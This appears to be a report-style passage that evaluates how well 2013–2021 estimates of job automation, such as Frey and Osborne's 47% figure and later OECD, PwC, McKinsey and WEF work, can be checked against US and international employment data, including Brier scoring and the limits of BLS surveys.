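# Scoring Past Automation Scenarios Against Labor Market Data

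## Scenarios, forecasts and why the usual scores do not apply

Between 2013 and 2021, economists, consultancies and international bodies published widely cited estimates of which occupations machines could take over. Enough years have passed to compare those estimates with employment data, which national statistical agencies collect in great detail. The comparison is difficult because most of the estimates gave no probability for anything a statistician could later observe. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, can be scored at the end of the day because it gives a probability and people know whether it rained.

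How far such work can be scored depends on whether it presents a scenario, a forecast or a projection. Writers on the future use these words loosely, often for the same thing, but the differences matter for scoring.

### One occupation, three kinds of statement

Take software developers in the United States and the year 2035.

A forecast states what will happen, ideally with a probability. Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities for future events, and its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines their answers to questions about American jobs. On 5 December 2026, the combined forecast of 61 people for software developers had a median change in employment of −10.4% from 2025 to 2035, meaning they saw even odds of a result above or below that figure. They gave a 25% chance of a fall of more than 31.8% and a 25% chance of growth of more than 4.9%.

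A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment figures, publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation. Its stated assumptions include an economy at roughly full employment, no pandemic or major new war, and technology changing at about its past pace. Under these assumptions, the BLS projects 10% employment growth between 2025 and 2035 for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers combined, a slightly wider group than developers alone.

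The two figures differ by about twenty points, but neither is necessarily wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes an assumption about technology that rules out much of what the Metaculus forecasters are worried about, and it adds that its methods do not suit extremely rapid structural change. The forecasts for total employment give a rough idea of how much such an assumption can matter. The BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment growing 3.5% by 2035, from 170.3 to 176.2 million. The Metaculus median is −2.2%, but it rises to +0.7%, closing about half the gap, when forecasters are asked to assume that AI systems stop improving on benchmark tests.

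A scenario describes one way the future could go under stated assumptions, usually without a probability. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints about "confusion" suggest. The shared definition they found is a plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces, that belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Two invented scenarios for software developers, neither with a probability, show what such a set could look like. In the first, AI agents write nearly all routine code, software becomes cheap, and firms order so much more of it that they keep every developer they have. In the second, the agents are just as good, but firms want little extra software and employ a third fewer developers.

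The label on a published work is a poor guide to whether it is a scenario or a forecast. The BLS says its figures are "a projection and not a forecast", but on the same page calls them "likely outcomes". It is more reliable to check whether the work gives an outcome that someone can observe by a set date and a probability for that outcome.

### The Brier score, and the number it needs

The standard grade for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

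Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and o the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Two of the Metaculus forecasts for 2035 will do as an example, with outcomes invented for the purpose:

- Registered nurses grow by more than 1.4%: stated probability 0.75. Suppose they do not. (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625.
- Software developers grow by more than 4.9%: stated probability 0.25. Suppose they do not. (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625.

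The mean score is 0.3125. Someone who answered 0.5 to both questions would have scored 0.25, so the forecasters would have done worse than that. Two questions prove very little, though, and a fair assessment needs dozens.

Forecasters trust this score because it rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Raising a probability to sound bold, or lowering it to sound prudent, therefore increases the penalty on average.

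The story in which firms employ a third fewer developers cannot be scored this way, because it gives no p to put into the formula. A checker could supply one, but the score would then depend on the checker's own guess. If the story failed to come true, a p of 0.1 would give a penalty of 0.01, while a p of 0.9 would give 0.81. The BLS figure of 10% and the automation estimates also give no p for the formula. The best known of these estimates, a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, has figures between 0 and 1, but they concern what machines could do, not how many jobs will be lost.

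### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Scenario planners deliberately left out probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the practice to Herman Kahn, who in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war to show the US Air Force how many different outcomes were possible. Pierre Wack, whose team at Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business in 1972, had another reason. He thought corporate strategists had become addicted to financial forecasts, and probabilities would have made his scenarios look like more forecasts.

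Their successors argue that once a team names a "most likely" scenario, managers plan for that one and neglect the others, although an unlikely scenario may pose the biggest threat. They also report that a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Some experimental evidence supports the planners' claim that their method widens thinking. In a controlled experiment described in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025), an adapted form of scenario planning prompted people to consider surprising extremes.

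A more awkward objection is that probabilities have to be spread over everything that could happen, and a handful of stories seldom covers everything. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of energy scenarios in which the electricity price follows a set path. The real price will almost certainly follow some other path, so a probability for any one scenario means almost nothing. The two developer stories have the same defect, since employment might fall by a tenth, which neither story covers. Scenario writers can avoid this by using bands (high, medium, low), but then somebody has to decide what value "high" should take in a model.

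National Grid, which draws up energy scenarios for Britain, took the planners' position. "We do not apply probabilities to any of our scenarios," its outlook manager Gary Dolphin said in 2014. He also called the scenarios equally plausible and said that together they formed an envelope containing the true future. Wheatcroft and his co-authors remark that "equally plausible" comes close to saying that no scenario is more likely than another, which is itself a judgment about probability. Anyone can check afterwards whether the future fell within the envelope.

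The critics argue that scenarios are hard to use without probabilities. In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, a report from the EDHEC business school, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) point out that the price of an asset is the discounted expectation of its future cash flows, which weights each payoff by its probability. Suppose a power station is worth 100 if climate policy tightens slowly and 60 if it tightens abruptly. Without a probability for the abrupt case, its value could be anything from 60 to 100. They argue that policymakers have the same problem, because they cannot tell a remote danger from a pressing one. Users of climate scenarios also lack the decades of market data that help users of ordinary financial scenarios judge how severe a scenario is.

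Rebonato and his co-authors then show that it can be done. One of their two methods looks for the distribution that assumes the least while fitting a few constraints. The main constraints are that the world will not spend a larger share of its income on cutting emissions than it now spends on health care, and that today's carbon permit prices roughly reflect actual policy. The method gives a median warming of about 2.75°C by 2100 and a 35–40% chance of passing 3°C. Both constraints are open to dispute, but readers can at least see which assumptions to challenge.

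Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that nobody can fully quantify the uncertainties in a large energy model, so nobody can quantify the probabilities either. To show how quickly a central case becomes unreliable, they note that with 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, the odds are about even that at least one falls more than two standard deviations from its middle value. They think modellers should use the results to explain how the energy system works rather than to make predictions.

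Millett supports assigning probabilities to scenarios when a team has the time, the budget and the inclination. He has an interest in that answer, having run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that assigns starting probabilities to the factors in a scenario and then adjusts each one for its effect on the others. His best point still holds. Teams do not treat scenarios equally even when told to, he writes, but drift towards the ones they find interesting, which are often the ones they hope for. Stating probabilities makes them look at the likely scenario that nobody likes.

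*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review that RAND researchers wrote for the European Environment Agency, offers a more usable rule. Drawing on work about climate scenarios, it suggests that probabilities help most when a few measurable quantities distinguish the scenarios and the readers are many and varied, and least when the scenarios are rich narratives for a small, familiar audience. By that rule, probabilities would have been especially useful for the automation estimates, because their headline results were simple percentages and their readers ranged from ministers to school leavers.

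### How rarely anyone checks

Few people go back and evaluate scenarios. The RAND researchers gathered 52 studies that do so in some way, and found little compelling evidence for the benefits that advocates often claim. Only one study measured whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. It found a correlation with profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, which is thin support for a method used around the world. The researchers found no study that had thoroughly tested, after the event, whether scenario work leads organisations to more robust strategies.

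Those studies examine whether scenarios help the people who use them. Researchers seem to have paid just as little attention to whether the world came to resemble the scenarios. Howerton and Lessler (2025), who study epidemics and ecology, write in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* that scenario projections are "rarely evaluated retrospectively". They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the task, because at most one of several scenarios can come true and usually none does exactly. According to Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, even agreed standards for judging a scenario's quality are scarce.

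Energy is a partial exception. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* highlights a 2025 paper by Lopez and colleagues that compares past scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA) with how the energy system developed. In *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), the IEA introduces its latest scenarios with the words "none of which is a forecast". Checking past scenarios still seems right, because governments and investors plan around them. Elder and colleagues, citing other checks of this kind, conclude that reality has diverged significantly from energy projections. Solar panels and batteries repeatedly improved faster than modellers expected.

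### Order, direction and size

A checker can still test an automation estimate that gives no probabilities on order, direction and size. The order is right if the occupations ranked as more exposed did worse than those ranked as safer. The direction is right if the occupations marked for decline shrank. The size is right if the changes were close to the published figures. The same estimate can pass one test and fail another. The table below compares the Metaculus medians for 2035 with invented outcomes.

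| Occupation | Forecast change | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +20% |
| Engineers | +4.9% | +12% |
| Software developers | −10.4% | +3% |

The predicted order of the three occupations is correct, the direction of change is right for two of them, and the sizes are off by 9.6 points on average. A reader could have used the predictions to see which career looked safest, but not to judge whether to expect layoffs among developers. Order is the easiest of the three tests to pass, and it is the only one available for many automation studies, because they ranked occupations without estimating how many jobs would be lost or by when.

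None of the three deals with misses that occur because the assumptions did not hold. Howerton and Lessler imagine an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel, and then sees a rise of 3%. Both projections will look wrong, even if the airline's calculations are correct. Similarly, a pandemic would have occurred in the fifth year of a ten-year employment projection made in 2015 under the assumptions the BLS now lists, which do not include one. Part of any miss in 2025 would be scenario deviation, the error caused by the world departing from the assumptions, and part would be model error, which would have remained even if the assumptions had held.

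Blaming a failed assumption can easily become an excuse, since an author whose figures missed can nearly always find one. The defence is worth considering only if the author wrote the assumption down beforehand, precisely enough for someone else to check whether it held.

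## What the automation forecasts of 2013–2021 claimed

Much of the argument about automation in these years goes back to a workshop at Oxford University in early 2013, where machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do all the work of certain occupations. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) used those judgments to estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. A journal version appeared online in 2016 and is usually cited as 2017. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique that explains much of how the estimate works, notes that Google Scholar listed more than 4,100 citations of the study by August 2019. Researchers for the OECD and the consultancy PwC later built on the same work.

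### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, which follows explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made that assumption too narrow. Given enough data, they argued, machines could already do almost any task except those that run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. They expressed the idea as a production function:

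Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is output, L_S is labour in tasks that machines can do, L_NS is labour in bottleneck tasks, C is computer capital, and β sets the weight of the bottleneck tasks. Because the function adds C to L_S, computing replaces labour one for one. As computing gets cheaper, employers buy more of it and workers move to the bottleneck tasks, so the model has no lasting unemployment. Yet the phrase "jobs at risk" sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment, and in the slides *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, BLS economist Handel finds the study ambiguous about whether it predicts that or mass reallocation.

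The function explains why the bottlenecks matter, but the 47% comes from a separate procedure with four stages.

In the first stage, the workshop, Frey and Osborne and the machine learning researchers picked 70 occupations and read their task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database. They asked whether, given plenty of data, someone could specify each occupation's tasks well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to do them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Coelli and Borland count 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and technical writers. Surgeons, plumbers, waiters and chief executives got a 0.

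Frey and Osborne then chose nine job characteristics from O*NET to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stand for social intelligence. O*NET rates how much of each characteristic an occupation requires. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

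In the third stage a statistical classifier learned how the 70 labels go with the nine characteristics. It gives each occupation a hidden score f, higher for occupations that resemble those labelled 1, and a standard formula turns f into a number between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives 0.5, an f of 0.85 gives about 0.7, and an f of 3 gives about 0.95. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0, was 0.894. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a simpler linear model scored 0.827. They then applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data.

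Finally, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. Based on 2010 employment, 47% of jobs were high risk, 19% medium and 33% low. The 702 occupations had about 138 million jobs, so the high-risk group had about 65 million. The 47% includes all workers in an occupation whether its probability is 0.71 or 0.99, but none in an occupation at 0.69.

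### How much depends on the cut-off

Coelli and Borland recalculated the headline figure at other cut-offs and with two simpler classifiers of their own. Their data exclude the self-employed, so their figure at the 0.7 cut-off is 48.2%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Linear logit | Non-linear logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
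| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

With the same probabilities, the share of American jobs at high risk could be almost two thirds or less than a third, depending on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.65 raises the share to 52.9%. Coelli and Borland call the choice of cut-off necessarily arbitrary, which seems right. The choice of classifier matters less at 0.7, where the three results are within seven percentage points of each other, than at 0.95, where they are thirty points apart.

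A cut-off is also an odd way to summarise probabilities. If two occupations of equal size have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.68, a cut-off of 0.7 puts 50% of jobs at high risk, while averaging the probabilities gives an expected share of 70%. If Frey and Osborne had meant their numbers as ordinary forecasts, the average would have been the natural headline figure, and it needs no cut-off.

Most of the probabilities lie near 0 or near 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne took this to mean that automation would come in two waves, separated by a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland have a better explanation, based on the method. The formula that turns f into P tends to push values towards 0 and 1, and the workshop had labelled about half of its occupations 1 and half 0. A classifier of this kind would probably produce two clusters however technology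 developed.

### What is wrong with the labels

The classifier's good test results show that it can reproduce the workshop's opinions. Handel's main complaint is that nobody checked those opinions against evidence from outside the workshop. He also lists occupations whose high automatability ratings he finds implausible, including roofers, models, animal breeders and personal care aides.

Coelli and Borland examine how the occupations were labelled. Accountants and auditors got a 1, yet their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in a firm's operations. Frey and Osborne asked the experts to assume that big data was available. But gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, and 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled 1 score average or above for it. Frey and Osborne also do not explain how they combined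 the experts' opinions. Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists overrate technology, much as surgeons have been known to overrate surgery.

Coelli and Borland's most telling finding is that occupations with an automation probability near 1 demand more manual dexterity, more finger dexterity and more work in cramped spaces than occupations near 0. Frey and Osborne chose dexterity as a bottleneck, so jobs that need a lot of it should have low probabilities. Frey and Osborne's own averages show the same pattern for manual dexterity, at 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group, but they concluded from these figures that progress in robotics would determine what happened to the medium-risk occupations. Coelli and Borland think the problem lies mainly in the hand labels, because it persisted in weaker form when they swapped in their simpler classifiers.

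Frey and Osborne anticipated some of this. They treated each label as a noisy measurement of the truth, so the model could depart from a label that did not fit the pattern, and they argued that labelling only the clearest cases reduced errors. These are reasonable protections against scattered mistakes, but they do not help if the experts shared a bias, because the classifier would learn it too.

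### Why the probabilities cannot be Brier-scored

Scenario stories have no probability to put into the Brier score. Frey and Osborne give 702 probabilities, but nobody can supply the outcomes.

The event that Frey and Osborne forecast is whether machines really can do all the work of an occupation. By their own account, nobody can settle that until machines have taken the occupation over, and they set no date for it. They give bookkeeping clerks a probability of 0.98. If a checker rules that machines can do all of their tasks, the squared-error penalty is (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004. If the checker rules that they cannot, it is (0.98 − 0)² = 0.9604. No agency records which ruling is right. The BLS counts bookkeeping clerks, but the count could fall because firms had moved the work abroad, or hold up because firms had not yet bought software that already existed.

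Strictly speaking, these probabilities predict only whether the workshop would have given an occupation a 1. Researchers could have a similar panel label the other 632 occupations and then compute a Brier score. That score would measure how well the classifier imitates experts, but not whether the experts were right.

Frey and Osborne write that the ideal experiment would compare two identical closed economies, one with the new technology and falling computer prices and one without. No one can run that experiment, so anyone checking the published numbers has to decide what they mean for the one economy we have. There are at least three ways to interpret them.

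### Could be automated, first in line, or lost

The narrowest reading is that machines could technically do this share of the work. Frey and Osborne defend this reading in their section on limitations, where they write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out factors including wages, the price of equipment, labour shortages, regulation and public resistance. They also did not count automation that takes over part of a job and frees the worker for other tasks. Elsewhere they say they do not try to forecast changes in the occupational make-up of the labour market. Under this reading, employment data can neither confirm nor refute the 47%.

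The probabilities can also be read as a ranking, in which occupations with higher probabilities should be affected by automation sooner. Frey and Osborne suggest this when they write that the probability axis "can be seen as a rough timeline". This reading gives an order that can be tested, but no forecast of how many jobs will be lost. Coelli and Borland chose it for their own test, and asked only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew faster.

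Frey and Osborne disclaim any prediction that the jobs will disappear, but more than once their wording implies one. They write in the introduction that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". They find that most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support staff and production workers, "are likely to be substituted by computer capital". They expect remaining production employment to diminish over the next decades, though "from a technological capabilities point of view". In the conclusion they define jobs at risk as "jobs we expect could be automated relatively soon". That definition combines a forecast ("expect") with a claim about technical ability ("could"), so readers could take it as either.

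Many read Frey and Osborne's study as a forecast. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, writes in *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* that the study predicted that 47% of US jobs "could be lost due to automation". Some went further and treated its probabilities as shares of jobs that would be lost. Handel quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in 2017 ridiculed the idea that the United States would go from 1 million grounds and maintenance workers to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, even though no robots were doing those jobs at the time. That drop seems to come from misreading a 0.95 probability as a 95% cut, which Frey and Osborne never claimed.

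The forecast's date is as unclear as its outcome. Frey and Osborne wrote "perhaps a decade or two" and called the number of years unspecified. Handel counts from the 2010 employment data and gets 2020 or 2030. Counting from publication gives 2023 or 2033. The RSA, a British charity, said in *How many jobs will robots replace and why does everyone disagree* (2017) that the estimate was for 2030, though the study named no year.

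I would not hold the authors to the job-loss reading after so plain a disclaimer, although they bear some of the blame for it.

Even under the technical reading, people can dispute what counts as evidence. *Automation and the future of work*, an explanation on the Oxford Martin School's website, cites the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the approach was right. Eatsa showed that a restaurant can run without waiters, but it was not evidence that waiters in general were about to lose their jobs.

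### The estimates that reused the labels

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, while Frey and Osborne had treated whole occupations as automatable. For example, only 24% of bookkeeping clerks can do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. The share is 4% for retail salespeople, whose probability of automation Frey and Osborne put at 0.92.

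Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for individual workers, using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks people what they do at work. The survey data give only broad occupational groups, so each American worker could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Arntz and colleagues made a copy of the worker for each match and fitted a model that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks, education, pay and other traits. They then gave more weight to the copies whose probabilities were closest to the prediction and refitted the model, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. They applied the final model to workers in 21 countries. Only 9% of jobs had an automation probability of 70% or more, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

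Part of the drop from 47% to 9% may come from coarse data rather than the task-based method. Coelli and Borland point out that PIAAC distinguishes only 39 occupational groups. Suppose a group contains two occupations of the same size, one with an automation probability of 0.95 and the other 0.35. A model that cannot tell them apart puts everyone near 0.65, and the whole group falls below the cut-off. The reply on the Oxford Martin School page is that differences within occupations probably play a minor role, since a taxi driver's or cashier's job is much the same everywhere.

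Arntz and colleagues are stricter than Frey and Osborne about how to interpret their 9% figure. They write that it "must not be equated with actual or expected employment losses", because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates jobs. Their main conclusion, that automation is "unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs", is still a forecast, but it rests more on their review of how labour markets adjust than on the 9%.

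Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, tried to get closer to the original. They started with the Canadian part of PIAAC because its much finer occupational codes let them identify the occupations that the workshop had labelled. They trained a model on those workers' answers about tasks similar to the bottlenecks, then applied it to 32 countries. According to Hyee, in the OECD review *Technological change and the labour market*, 14% of jobs on average had a probability of automation above 70%, and 10% did in the United States. Jobs at 50–70% faced significant change. Quintini (2019), in a slide presentation of the work with the same title, warns of a "potential over-estimate at low end", which presumably means low-skilled jobs.

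The job-loss reading came from the OECD itself, whose *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) includes the heading "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". The trade site Robotics & Automation News then ran the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018), though the article quotes an OECD official on the "considerable uncertainty" of the estimates. The wording had gone from "could" to "may be lost" to "will end" within a few weeks. A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), moved back towards the technical reading. It found that machines could readily replicate only 18 to 27% of the skills and abilities that the highest-risk occupations need, and concluded that those jobs would change but not disappear completely.

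PwC's 2018 international study also builds on Frey and Osborne and on Arntz and colleagues. It used data on the tasks of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries to estimate the share of existing jobs that might be at high risk of automation by the 2030s. It also added a timetable, dividing automation into three waves that it expected to run to the early 2020s, the late 2020s and the mid-2030s. These dates make the estimate easier to check, but they apply to jobs at risk, and a job can be at risk for years while someone still does it.

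In all of these estimates, low-paid workers with little education face the highest risk. The estimates share the workshop's labels, so an error in the labels would affect all of them, and their agreement does not amount to several independent findings.

### Forecasts of adoption and of jobs

According to Handel, BLS economists preparing projections distinguish whether a technology is feasible, whether someone has introduced it, and how far it has spread. Frey and Osborne estimated only feasibility, while McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, tried in 2017 to estimate the spread as well. It divided jobs into activities and estimated how many hours of work machines might take over by 2030 under slow, medium and fast adoption. It then compared the jobs displaced with the new ones that rising incomes, ageing populations and investment might create.

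McKinsey's scenarios for the hours of work that machines would take over are much closer to a claim about employment than anything in Frey and Osborne, and their range from slow to fast adoption can be tested. They are still scenarios, because McKinsey did not say how likely each speed was. Hours taken over by machines are also hard to observe, since statistical agencies count the hours people work, which depend on much besides automation.

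For its *Future of Jobs* reports of 2016, 2018 and 2020, the World Economic Forum asked large employers which roles they expected to cut or add over the next few years, and drew totals from the answers. These are forecasts of jobs, with end dates of 2020, 2022 and 2025, so it is right to read them as predictions of job losses. It is hard to check whether automation caused the losses, because official statistics show how many accounting clerks there are but not how many lost their jobs to software. The 2016 and 2018 forecasts also ended during or just after a pandemic that employers had not planned for. Large employers' expectations may also be a poor guide to what small employers will do.

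The UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body, is at the other extreme. In 2014 it published four scenarios for British work in 2030, one that continued existing trends and three that introduced some kind of disruption. They are planning scenarios, meant to help employers and policymakers prepare. None of the three readings of Frey and Osborne fits them well, because automation is only one of the forces they include. A checker can test whether the four scenarios together covered what happened, but not fully until 2030.

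### Exposure scores

Around 2018, several groups of economists moved from estimating the share of jobs at risk to scoring how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated tasks for their suitability for machine learning and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans looked at the abilities that occupations rely on and assessed which ones AI had recently made the most progress in. Michael Webb compared the text of patents with job descriptions, reasoning that patents show what inventors are trying to make machines do.

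These scores have no cut-off or date, and a high score can mean that AI replaces workers or that it helps them. They therefore avoided much of the trouble that the 47% estimate caused. Only the ranking can be checked, and checking it requires an extra assumption about whether exposure is good or bad for employment.

The newer rankings also differ from the older ones. Hyee reports that when she and a colleague extended the measure of Felten, Raj and Seamans to 23 OECD countries, managers, chief executives and science and engineering professionals were among the most exposed, and cleaners and food preparation assistants were among the least. In the Oxford workshop, chief executives got a 0, while dishwashers and fast-food cooks got a 1. Part of the difference is that Frey and Osborne included robots, while the newer scores focus on AI software. But the two rankings cannot both be accurate as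 forecasts of job losses.

### What can be checked by December 2026

| Work | Unit | Outcome | Horizon | Range | Checkable by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 702 US occupations | Machines could do all tasks | "Perhaps a decade or two" | 47% of jobs at a 0.7 cut-off; no range given | Order of occupations; direction only under the job-loss reading |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual jobs, 21 countries | Probability of automation of at least 70% | No date of their own | 9% on average, 6–12% by country | Order of occupations and countries |
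| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual jobs, 32 countries | Probability of automation above 70% | No date of their own | 14% on average, 10% in the US | Order of occupations and countries |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Work activities | Hours automated, jobs displaced and created | 2030 | Slow to fast adoption | Progress so far only |
| PwC, 2018 | Individual jobs, 29 countries | Share of jobs at high risk | Three waves to the mid-2030s | One share for each wave | Order; the first wave's period is over |
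| World Economic Forum, 2016–2020 | Roles at large employers | Jobs cut and added | 2020, 2022 and 2025 | Single totals | Direction and rough size, but not cause |
| UK Commission for Employment and Skills, 2014 | The British labour market | Four stories about work | 2030 | The spread of the four stories | Progress so far only |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Tasks, combined into occupations | Suitability for machine learning | None | Scores only | Order, given an assumed direction |
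| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Occupations, through abilities | Exposure to progress in AI | None | Scores only | Order, given an assumed direction |
| Webb | Occupations, through patents | Overlap with patented technology | None | Scores only | Order, given an assumed direction |

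## The employment data used to check them

Checking the order, direction or size of these estimates requires a count of the workers in each occupation on at least two dates. The United States has three such counts, all from the BLS, and they differ by millions of workers. Checks across countries rely on national labour force surveys, which give much less detail about occupations.

### Employers, households and the projections files

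The most detailed count of jobs is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers. Twice a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and state agencies ask nearly 190,000 workplaces what jobs their employees do and what they earn. Each annual release pools three years of answers from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. The newest release, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (BLS, 2026), came out on 15 May 2026 and covers May 2025. It counts 155.5 million jobs in about 830 occupations. About two thirds of the sampled workplaces responded. OEWS leaves out the self-employed, private household workers, and most of agriculture.

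The Employment Projections files fill most of those gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds them by combining OEWS with a separate payroll survey and the Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies data on the self-employed, according to its *Employment Projections Data Overview*. The newest files, which the BLS released on 27 August 2026, show about 15 million more jobs in 2025 than OEWS does.

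The extra workers are concentrated in certain occupations, so mixing the two sources can produce false growth rates. Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives both counts for occupations that writers on automation often cite. OEWS had 888,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2009, and the projections files had 1.49 million in 2018. Comparing those two numbers gives 68% growth, but in the projections files alone the occupation shrank by 0.3% between 2008 and 2018.

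The CPS is the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Its respondents describe their own work, so it includes the self-employed and household workers, and it records age, sex and education, which OEWS does not. It is also the most up to date of the three, with figures only weeks old in December 2026. But its sample is far smaller, so its figures for small occupations are volatile. The BLS codes CPS jobs with the Census Bureau's own list of occupations and warns that comparing data on the 1990 version of that list with later data requires major adjustments.

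A study may name one data source and use another. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with later employment. Its introduction names the CPS, but its method section names OEWS, which is where its numbers come from.

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, by the OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez (2021), is the main check for other countries. It followed jobs in 21 countries over about a decade using labour force surveys, which are household surveys like the CPS. Its data have only 38 occupational groups, and groups that broad can hide changes in individual occupations. In the American projections files, the number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018, while the numbers of cashiers and retail salespersons grew by 3% and 0.5%. A single sales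 group containing all three would have shrunk by only 0.6%.

### The BLS's warning about its own survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis", according to its OEWS *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The BLS designed the survey to describe one moment in great detail, by area and industry, so comparing its results across years causes problems.

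One problem is that each set of estimates pools six survey rounds from three years. Suppose firms halved their use of some occupation in the summer of 2024. Four of the six rounds behind the May 2025 estimates date from before the cut, so if each round counts equally, the estimates will fall by only about 17%. The full 50% will not appear until the May 2027 estimates. This lag hardly matters for comparisons over ten or fifteen years, because it is about the same at both ends. It matters a lot for generative AI, because the oldest round in the May 2025 estimates is from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

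The other problem is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) keeps changing the survey, often for good reasons. The table below lists the main changes since 2010, most of them from the history in the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* handbook.

| May estimates | Change |
|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Mixture of 2000 and 2010 SOC codes |
| 2012 | First estimates wholly on the 2010 SOC |
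| 2017 | Ten combined categories in place of 21 occupations; some home care employers included for the first time |
| 2019–2020 | Mixture of 2010 and 2018 SOC codes |
| 2020–2021 | Lower response rates during the pandemic |
| 2021 | First estimates wholly on the 2018 SOC; new estimation method |

The new method, called MB3, fills in data for each workplace that the BLS did not sample, or that did not respond, using a weighted mix of responses from about ten similar workplaces. BLS research found it more accurate than the old method, but it makes estimates from before and after 2021 less comparable. A smaller change came in late 2017. Until then, many employers had to classify their staff using a printed list of occupations for their industry. Now they send in job titles and duties, and BLS staff choose the occupation codes. An occupation's count can therefore change because different people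 are classifying the jobs.

Frey and Osborne used employment in 2010, which is one of the mixed years. The longest run of estimates on the codes they used covers only six years, from 2012 to 2018.

### Following home care workers through the codes

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) gives each occupation a code, and anyone checking a forecast has to match the codes it used with those in today's data. This matching goes wrong, for example, with personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life.

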